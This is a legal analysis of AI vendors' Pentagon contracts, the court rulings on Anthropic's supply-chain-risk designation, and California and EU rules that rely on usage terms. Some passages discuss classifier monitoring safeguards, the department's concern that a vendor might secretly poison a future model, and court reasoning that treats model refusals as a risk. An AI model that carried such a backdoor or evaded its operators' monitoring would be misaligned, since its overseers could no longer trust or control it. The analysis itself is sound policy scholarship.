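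The next sentence forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", a condition that Anthropic's ban did not have. The condition matters because no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a letter to Hegseth. The department's main policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If the department decides that a particular weapon needs no human control, OpenAI's clause does not forbid using the system to direct it.

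The February text on surveillance similarly required the department to follow the Fourth Amendment, several intelligence laws and its own directives when handling private information. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". The department already had to follow these rules, but including them in the contract could give OpenAI grounds to end the deal if the department broke them. The text did not clearly forbid any surveillance that the law allowed.

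After criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment on March 2. Under the new text, nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use its services without a new agreement.

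This is much closer to a named prohibition. The new language begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so the department could argue that it bans only unlawful surveillance. But that reading would give the reference to bought data little effect, since buying such data is often legal. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a bigger gap, because the ban may not cover information about Americans that the department gathers while looking for something else. In July, Warren asked whether the department's AI contracts allow such incidental surveillance.

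On March 3, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that the two sides had not yet formally signed the revision. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only snippets of the deal, so outsiders could not verify its claims. In September, OpenAI said its signed agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons.

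### Whether a contract can freeze today's law

The government could loosen its rules on autonomous weapons after signing the contract. OpenAI maintains that this would not loosen the contract's terms, because they refer to the laws and policies "as they exist today". Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law on the day of signing.

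Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that OpenAI's published contract language doesn't fix the law as it stood at signing. Lawyers who want to do that can write a "freezing clause", which is found mainly in international investment agreements, but OpenAI's published text doesn't contain one. Such clauses would be unnecessary if "applicable law" already meant the law at signing.

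The closest precedent Howard and Versweyveld cite is *United States v. Winstar* (1996), which concerned savings banks that had made deals with federal regulators. The banks had agreed to comply with "all applicable" statutes and regulations, and Howard and Versweyveld say the Supreme Court read this as a duty to obey new laws as they took effect. If OpenAI's contract is read the same way, it refers to the law in force when the department uses the model.

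Howard and Versweyveld also argue that the government can't give up its power to change the law, but that argument is less relevant here. They cite *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), in which a railroad had promised a couple free travel for life and Congress later banned free passes. The Court refused to enforce the promise because the new law prohibited what the contract required. OpenAI's problem is a new law that permits what its contract forbids, and the department could comply with both the law and the contract by not using the model in that way.

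A contract could therefore probably hold the department to today's standards if it spelled them out. Anthropic's two bans restricted lawful conduct without limiting what Congress could do. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that even a clause explicitly freezing those standards would bind the government, because the sovereign acts doctrine protects it from liability when its general laws affect its own contracts. That defense seems weaker when a new law only permits conduct the contract forbids, since the government can still keep its promise.

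The best support for OpenAI's reading is that the contract cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, January 25, 2023, since a drafter might include a date to fix the version that applies. But Howard and Versweyveld read the sentence as merely describing the directive. Even if a court disagreed with them, the date would fix the version only for testing, because the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

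The department can change that policy without Congress, as Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI pointed out. Hegseth's January memorandum had already ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it. The memorandum also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which could include those in Directive 3000.09.

Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, endorsed an OpenAI employee's description of the clause as "all lawful use" followed by "window dressing". That seems about right for weapons. Howard and Versweyveld's analysis, published the day OpenAI announced its amendment, does not cover the new language on surveillance. That language describes the forbidden conduct in its own words, so changes in the law would affect it less.

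### An example with bought location data

Suppose an office in the department legally buys phone location records for a million Americans and asks a model to list everyone who regularly attends protests. Anthropic's terms forbid this as mass surveillance, even though the purchase was legal. OpenAI's February text allows it if the department's lawyers conclude that the analysis is also legal. The March amendment forbids it, because the office is deliberately monitoring Americans with commercial data.

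| Use of the bought records | Anthropic's defense terms | OpenAI, February 28 | OpenAI, March 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing protesters among a million Americans | Forbidden | Allowed if lawful | Forbidden |
| Following one American | Probably outside the ban, which covers "mass" surveillance | Allowed if lawful | Forbidden |
| Studying traffic at a foreign port, with some Americans in the data | Probably allowed | Allowed if lawful | Probably allowed, because any surveillance of Americans is unintended |

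The amendment is stricter than Anthropic's ban in one respect, because it doesn't require the surveillance to be "mass". Both leave key words undefined, so an official could call the first request research into crowd movements while a vendor calls it surveillance.

The department makes the first decision under all three texts, because its staff choose what to ask the model. Under the February text, it also judges whether the request is lawful, and OpenAI would have to show that the department had misread the law. Under the other two, the vendor could object that the request breaks the contract even if it is legal. A court might settle the dispute, but only if the vendor learns of the request, and Anthropic had no direct way to do that.

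### Cloud hosting as a safeguard

OpenAI argues that its deal is stronger than Anthropic's because it doesn't rely on contract terms alone. Its models run only in the cloud, with safeguards OpenAI controls, including classifiers it can update. Engineers with security clearances help the department use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI says this setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also believes the system can't power fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model running on the weapon itself.

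OpenAI criticized other developers for weakening their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. The court found that Claude Gov's monitoring tool could not block requests, which gives that criticism some support in Anthropic's case. Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a particular airstrike in Iran, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

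But OpenAI's classifiers may not have access to the facts that matter. A classifier might recognize a table of phone locations without having information about whose phones they are or why the office wants the analysis. It also can't detect whether an officer carefully reviews a list of targets or approves it in two seconds.

Running the model somewhere other than on the weapon is also only a partial safeguard, because a weapon with a data link could take instructions from a model in a data center. And models can contribute to an attack without controlling any weapon. Lawfare cites a Washington Post report that Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, was proposing targets in the Iran campaign. This isn't autonomous warfare if people review the proposals, but that review happens outside the model.

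In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Amodei runs a competitor and wrote the memo on the day the administration cut ties with Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily check either company's account. Biddle obtained a version of OpenAI's contract dated February 27, but the government had redacted the entire "System Oversight" section.

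Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that another document included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". This request raises the question of how much control OpenAI has over its safeguards. OpenAI responded that the document was the department's draft and that it had rejected the wording, which the signed contract does not contain. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The document is good evidence that the department wanted this wording, but not that OpenAI agreed to it.

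Even if the classifiers work well, OpenAI still has to decide how to respond to a breach. It has said it could terminate the contract, as with any contract, but doesn't expect a violation.

### What Google, xAI and the others accepted

Google agreed in April 2026 to let the department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to The Next Web, the contract states that the system is not meant for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and "should not be used" for either "without appropriate human oversight and control". This is weaker than a named prohibition, because "should not" may express an expectation, while "shall not" would impose a duty. The condition about human oversight could also apply to both uses, in which case the clause would not restrict mass surveillance that a person supervises.

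Google also has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that critics consider the safeguards largely symbolic for this reason. A vendor without a veto could still sue over a breach, but it would need a clear promise to enforce. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to Tom's Hardware, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full control of its own.

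Google defended the deal as a responsible way to support national security. It said in a statement, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, that it remained committed to the consensus that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. More than 580 Google employees had signed a letter urging the company to refuse.

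Google still declined some military work. In February, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. A company that accepts an all-lawful-uses clause can choose which products it builds, but it has much less control over how the customer uses a general-purpose model.

xAI reached a deal in February to put Grok on classified systems, but little is known about its terms. None of the xAI or Google documents that Biddle obtained has an oversight section like OpenAI's. That is weak evidence of a difference, because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

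On May 1 the department announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement omits the contract terms, so it doesn't show whether all eight accepted the same limits.

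The department said that having several suppliers would keep it from depending on one. Warren suspected that the department was also using the deals to pressure Anthropic, citing a New York Times report that officials hoped Anthropic would drop its reservations. In the July letter, Warren asked for the full text of all eight contracts and asked whether the department had offered any of the companies narrower language than it had offered Anthropic.

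Meanwhile, the department was replacing Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on August 31. Vincent (2026) also reported, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that as of September 11 the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

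## The court rulings on Anthropic's exclusion from defense work

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the order in a social media post at 3:47 p.m., just over an hour before Hegseth's deadline for the company to accept "all lawful uses". Agencies that already relied on Claude, such as the Department of War, had six months to phase it out.

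About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier's products from covered procurement on national-security grounds. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped an airline that carries troops from using Claude to answer passengers' emails.

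Anthropic challenged these actions in two courts. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. In September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations under separate statutes, though their reasoning conflicts in places.

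### Two designations under two statutes

Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. The government had rarely used either of the laws he cited. Lawfare found only one publicly reported use, in September 2025.

Section 3252 of Title 10 grew out of congressional concern in 2010 that suppliers could slip counterfeit or malicious code into military systems. Section 4713 of Title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and agencies across the government can use it. Both require a written finding that excluding a supplier is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

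| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | The department's national security systems | Covered information technology that an agency or its contractors use |
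| Advance notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required, unless an urgent national-security interest justifies a delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Because of the rule on where suppliers can sue, Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump and Hegseth post their orders |
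| March 3 | Hegseth signs both designations |
| By March 6 | The department's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and in the D.C. Circuit |
| March 26 | The California court temporarily blocks both orders and the Section 3252 designation |
| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to pause the Section 4713 designation |
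| August 27 | The California court rules largely for Anthropic |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the Section 4713 designation |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

The D.C. Circuit's April refusal let the department keep removing Claude while the California court protected Anthropic's other business. According to the Clearinghouse case database entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

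The government's lawyers read the Section 3252 designation much more narrowly than Hegseth's post had suggested. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the court that defense contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War. They could even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system, though the Department of War might forbid that by other means.

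### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin ruled that Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. To win such a claim, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can win if it proves that it would have done the same without the speech.

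The department argued that it acted only because Anthropic refused its contract term, not because the company advocated AI safety, which it had done for years without penalty before the refusal. This is a serious argument, because a customer can ordinarily drop a supplier that rejects its terms.

Lin found that the evidence pointed to retaliation. The department had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years, during which it granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. Nobody had recorded a concern about supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. In his post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Emil Michael complained in his four-page memorandum justifying the designation that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

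The department also did not act as if it feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, which the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a government might keep dealing with a supplier it distrusts if it badly needs the product.

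Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process under the Fifth Amendment by damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first telling the company why or letting it respond. Lin saw no emergency that would justify skipping those steps.

Advance notice might have changed the outcome, because the main concern in the memorandum was based on a technical mistake. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic can't access it. To change the model, the company has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

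Within weeks, the department dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model. Lin answered that the department decides when to install new models and had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such tampering. Many other suppliers could also try to hide something in an update, so this risk was not unique to Anthropic.

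Lin held that Section 3252 targets covert acts by adversaries, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. The department had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation, which made the reasons look like an afterthought. The department told Congress that less intrusive measures were unavailable but did not discuss any.

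Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings between defense contractors and Anthropic was the broadest measure in the dispute, and the government conceded that no statute allowed him to impose it. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns.

Lin did not accept all of Anthropic's claims. She rejected its argument that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. She also ruled for several agencies on some or all claims because they had taken no action or only interim steps. She accepted that the department could choose its AI vendor, and her ruling did not require it to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully ending contracts.

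The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objected to the judgment the next day. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. That concern applies even if no one suspects Anthropic of sabotage, and a similar concern prevailed in the D.C. Circuit.

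### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk under Section 4713. The majority relied mainly on restrictions that Anthropic openly builds into its models. For example, the company blocks Claude from helping to make biological or nuclear weapons and trains it on written principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom.

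More than once, these restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. Lin had treated the best-known case, the 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a minor problem. The majority took such refusals as evidence that Anthropic's choices could determine whether Claude did what the government asked.

The wording of Section 4713 helped the department because it covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation, whereas Section 3252 requires an "adversary". The majority read manipulation as not requiring a bad motive. A company that trains a model to refuse certain requests may be acting on principle, but it is still controlling how the customer can use the product.

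Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind. The surrounding text gives this objection some force, because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so a court could read it as covering only similarly hostile acts. If it covers every design choice that limits a product, it might cover ordinary safety features.

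The majority's concern about influence also applies despite the finding that deployed models are static. The department wants new models soon after their release, and Anthropic trains each one, so the company has continuing influence over what the military's software will do, even without a backdoor. The department can test a new model before installing it, but no test can include every request that staff might make during a war.

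On the First Amendment, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, the majority found that the department had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given it a fair chance to object.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic fit the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. That was the majority's position, so the summary probably omits a "not" and is not a reliable source for Henderson's reasoning.

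### The Venezuela operation

Part of the department's case concerned the January 2026 military operation in Venezuela. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation while speaking to one of the department's software suppliers. Michael wrote that the existing terms clearly permitted this use, and that raising the question during active operations increased the risk of relying on Anthropic.

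Anthropic said it had no objection, and Amodei told the department so before the February 27 orders. Lin, who did not name the operation, noted that the evidence didn't show whether the executive had doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else. Michael also had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop the use.

The D.C. Circuit majority described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. It held that the dispute left the department unsure whether Claude would perform "as needed and intended".

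The two accounts differ less than they seem to, since neither describes any interference with an operation. A commander might still worry that a supplier who questions one operation could withhold the next model or train it to refuse. The episode is reasonable evidence that the terms caused uncertainty, but weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage anything.

### How both rulings can stand

Lin had no power to review the Section 4713 designation, because Congress reserved such challenges for the D.C. Circuit. That court was not reviewing Trump's order to all agencies, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings or the Section 3252 designation. The two statutes also define the risk differently, so a supplier that falls outside Section 3252 because it isn't an adversary can still come within Section 4713.

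Suppose a company writes radar software for the department and scheduling software for hospitals. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the department keep Claude out of the radar software, but Lin's ruling bars it from punishing the company for using Claude in the hospital software. Civilian agencies can also buy Claude, and GSA expanded its discount deal with Anthropic in October.

The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, after the same negotiations. The D.C. Circuit took the department's reasons largely from a memorandum by Under Secretary Michael, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Lin had apparently examined the same memorandum. Michael wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and rose again when the company took the dispute to the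 press. The majority's account matches the complaint about terms, while Lin gave more weight to the complaint about publicity.

The rulings may differ partly because the cases differed in scope. Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer than when it regulates other people's conduct. Lin held that the measures before her went well beyond a customer's choice, since they reached civilian agencies and private business. The D.C. Circuit's case concerned only the department's own supply chain.

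The rulings are also in tension over notice. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from August 18, which held that the government should have let the technology company Hesai respond before labeling it a Chinese military company. Five weeks later, the same court accepted the government's after-the-fact notice to Anthropic. Section 4713 expressly allows delayed notice in urgent cases, so the remaining disagreement is over whether Anthropic's case was urgent.

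### What neither court decided

Neither court decided whether Anthropic's two bans contractually bound the department. Anthropic was not suing to enforce them, and the companies that had agreed to the policy were the platforms that supplied Claude. A breach claim would have raised questions about who had promised what to whom, and what Anthropic had lost.

Neither court found that the department had broken a ban in Anthropic's policy. Amodei had said that Anthropic did not object to the disputed operation, and the D.C. Circuit could rule for the department without deciding whether the terms allowed it. The majority considered uncertainty about that question part of the risk. The lawsuits therefore have not settled what "mass surveillance" and "lethal autonomous warfare" mean in the policy.

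### The appeals

Anthropic's October 13 petition asks all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which courts seldom agree to do. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this court probably will agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. As of December 5, 2026, there was no known decision on the petition, so the September ruling stood.

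The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. No Ninth Circuit decision was known as of December 5. The appeal may matter less now because Lin decided in August to grant a permanent injunction. A challenge to her final judgment would give the Ninth Circuit a better chance to review the First Amendment findings.

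### What a vendor risks by refusing

A vendor can still refuse an all-lawful-uses clause, and the department can still buy from another vendor. Anthropic disputed neither point. The lawsuits were about what else the government may do to a company that refuses.

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the department can exclude the vendor from its own contracts and from other contractors' work for the department. A company that sells mainly through larger contractors could lose most of its defense revenue over one clause. The company would know this during negotiations, so the department may get the terms it wants without designating anyone.

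Lin's reading of Section 3252 gives such a vendor limited protection. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by stubbornly insisting on contract terms, but the department can instead use Section 4713, which doesn't require an adversary. The department would have to make the written findings and give the vendor a chance to respond, and any challenge would go to the court that has already ruled in the department's favor.

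Lin's First Amendment ruling mainly protects vendors that the government punishes for speaking publicly. A company that refused quietly and suffered the same exclusion would have less evidence of retaliation. Speaking out would strengthen its claim but also attract the attention that Lin found had provoked the government in this case.

The majority's reasoning could extend to other developers, since they also train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI, for example, says it controls the safeguards on the models it supplies to the department, and those safeguards could stop a lawful task just as Claude's training could. But OpenAI accepted the department's clause and Anthropic did not, which suggests that accepting the terms may matter more in practice than how much technical control a vendor keeps.

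CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling broadens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their legal position. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case, but the uncertainty is real. The Justice Department's assurance that contractors could use Claude to write software concerned Section 3252, so a contractor that relied on it under Section 4713 would be taking a risk. The simplest way to avoid that risk is to stop using Claude for defense work altogether.

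## Laws that rely on private terms or replace them

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War was about contract terms stricter than the law. Lawmakers can also write laws that rely on private terms. California briefly required AI providers to include a particular duty in their licenses, and the European Union's AI Act lets a provider avoid some duties by ruling out certain uses. Lawmakers can instead forbid a use directly, which reduces the need for private terms.

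A law that depends on a private term may stop working if a court refuses to enforce the term. Henderson and Lemley warn policymakers not to take use restrictions at face value before courts have tested them. How far that warning applies depends on the term's role in the law.

### California's short-lived contract requirement

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of generative AI to put a "latent disclosure" in the images, video and audio their systems produce. This hidden, machine-readable mark identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation. The act took effect on August 2, 2026, after the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed it.

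The mark is of little use if a company that licenses the system can turn it off. The original act therefore made providers "require by contract" that their licensees keep the system able to add the mark, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3*. A provider that knew a licensee had disabled the mark had to revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. This term protected a safety feature and did not ban any use, but it raises the same question about enforceability.

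The contract requirement lasted less than two months. California replaced it on September 30, 2026, by enacting Senate Bill 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new system as one of notice, remediation and reporting.

| | August 2 to September 30, 2026 | Since September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | Those with over a million monthly users | Any whose system is publicly accessible in California |
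| Duty when licensing the system | Put the duty to keep the mark in the contract | Notify the licensee of its duties under the act |
| Duty on learning that a licensee has disabled the mark | Revoke the license within 96 hours | Within 72 hours, either end the licensee's authorization or notify it of the breach |
| Licensee's duty | Stop using the system once the provider revokes the license | Within 96 hours of a notice, fix the system or stop using it, and report back |
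| If the licensee ignores a notice | No equivalent rule | The provider must report it to the state attorney general |

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and for providers each day counts as a separate violation, according to the bill text published by CalMatters (2026). A provider that did nothing for 30 days after its deadline could therefore owe $150,000. The daily-count provision doesn't mention licensees, so the company that disabled the mark might owe only $5,000, unless it also counts as a provider.

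### Why California dropped mandatory revocation

Open-source developers had objected that they could not revoke their licenses. In June, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs asked for changes. They argued that open-source licenses are meant to be permanent so that people can safely build on one another's work. They also thought revocation was unnecessary because the act already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy AI systems.

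The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, thought the companies were "purposely misunderstanding" open-source licensing. Its *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000* (2026), a template letter for citizens to send to legislators, pointed out that under the GPL, someone who can't satisfy both the license and another legal obligation already may not distribute the software at all. The letter is right that an open-source license doesn't excuse anyone from obeying a statute, but that doesn't explain how a developer could revoke a license it had promised never to revoke, which was the companies' main complaint.

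TechNet, a technology trade group, objected instead that the bill left model developers to police their customers, and it asked legislators to impose duties directly on licensees, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The final text addresses both objections. A provider can send a notice without revoking anything, and a licensee that receives the notice has a duty to the state.

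### What happens in California if the license fails

Suppose a phone-app company licenses an image generator and removes the code that adds the mark. A court then finds the license unenforceable, perhaps because nobody owns a copyright in the weights.

The original act might still have worked. The provider could comply by including the required term in its license and later revoking that license, whether or not it could have won a lawsuit over the term or the revocation. The statute itself required the app company to stop, but only once the provider had revoked the license. A provider that had granted an "irrevocable" license, as BigScience did for OpenRAIL-M, might have had no power to revoke it.

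The current act avoids most of this problem, because the app company's duty begins when it receives the notice. The provider doesn't need a contract claim, a copyright or a right to revoke.

The duty to respond to a notice still depends on the license, because it applies only to a "third-party licensee". Someone who downloads an unofficial copy of the model may never have accepted a license from the original provider. Two other rules in the act don't depend on a contract. Some of these people may count as providers themselves if they develop and publish a modified version, now that the law no longer exempts small systems. And from January 2027, websites that offer model files for download may not knowingly host systems that don't add the required marks.

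Even if every license were enforceable, violations would still be hard to detect. A provider has to act only if it knows about the change and can identify the licensee, and the act expressly doesn't require it to monitor or investigate. Someone who downloads a model and disables the mark on a home computer is therefore unlikely to receive a notice.

### Usage policies in the EU's model documentation

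Annexes XI and XII of the EU's AI Act require providers of general-purpose AI models to document "the acceptable use policies applicable" for regulators and for companies that build on the model. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

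This duty would still apply if a court ruled that a usage policy isn't binding, because the provider only has to document the policy. The act doesn't require the provider to show that it could win a lawsuit over the policy or that it has ever closed an account. Henderson and Lemley's warning applies strongly here, since a regulator who receives a long list of banned uses could mistake it for evidence that the bans work.

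The documentation might give the developer a small advantage in court, because a company that has received the policy can't easily claim it didn't know about the bans. The company may still not have agreed to them.

Open-weight models are exempt from these documentation duties if they don't pose systemic risk and are released under a free and open-source license, which must let people use, modify and distribute the model. A license that lists forbidden uses may not qualify, so developers that want to be sure of the exemption have a reason to drop their use restrictions and choose a license such as Apache 2.0. The AI Act may therefore discourage some developers from having use policies, even though it requires other developers to document theirs.

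### How a provider can rule out high-risk use

A private term has a more direct legal effect under Article 25 of the AI Act, which covers companies that turn somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one. If a recruitment agency buys a general-purpose assistant and turns it into a tool for ranking job applicants, the agency takes on the legal duties of a provider of a high-risk system, because hiring is one of the act's high-risk areas.

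The company that sold the assistant must normally help the agency comply. Under the 2026 amendments, it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give the agency access for testing, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. But it does not have to do any of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

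That exception does not require the seller's ban to be enforceable. One clear sentence in its terms might be enough, even if the seller never checked how customers used the product and could not realistically sue them. A seller therefore has a reason to ban high-risk uses even if it does not intend to stop them.

If the agency ignores the ban, it still has all the duties of a provider under the statute, but it has to meet them without the seller's help. For example, the seller may know that the assistant underrates applicants with gaps in their employment, while the agency may not find out until it has rejected hundreds of people. In that case, the unenforceable term protects the seller and makes it harder for the agency to comply with the law.

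In hiring, the current policies of Anthropic and OpenAI probably don't meet the exception. Both companies let customers use their models in some hiring decisions if a person reviews the results, so neither policy clearly rules out high-risk use. A separate contract could rule it out.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider's description of its product doesn't always determine whether a component counts as a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, says that a component has a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. But a component also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so a braking system would qualify even if its manufacturer called it a convenience feature.

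### A European duty that needs a working contract

Article 25 of the AI Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI model for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

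Suppliers of free and open-source tools are generally exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. Under a literal reading, a company that downloads Gemma 4 and builds it into a high-risk product would need an agreement with Google, even though the Apache license lets anyone use the model without contacting Google. GSA's draft AI clause had a similar problem with open-weight models.

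An unenforceable agreement would do more harm here than in the other European examples. The company would still have to prove that its product met the law's requirements, but it might have no way to make the supplier provide the information it needed. A regulator could penalize the company or keep the product off the market, which would protect the public from a badly documented product but wouldn't produce the missing documentation.

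Article 25 does not apply yet, so a provider that bans high-risk use gets no benefit under it from doing so. The 2026 amendments, in force since July 27, postponed the article along with the other main rules on high-risk systems. The rules for hiring, credit and the other uses listed in Annex III had been due to apply on August 2, 2026, and will now apply from December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2, 2028.

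### When the law forbids the use itself

The same amendments also ban using AI to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Many usage policies already prohibit this. xAI's, for example, forbids "nudifying" real people. To enforce that rule, xAI has to show that the user agreed to its terms, while the EU can enforce its ban without anyone's agreement.

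The ban on use applies to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. It therefore covers a business that sells fake nude images, but probably not a man who makes fake nudes of a neighbor for his own use. He may still be breaking criminal law and the provider's terms, so this part of the ban only partly replaces private terms.

The amendments also bar providers from offering a system designed to make such images. Providers may not offer a system that foreseeably and repeatedly makes them either, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Union lists "usage restrictions" among the possible safeguards, along with training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

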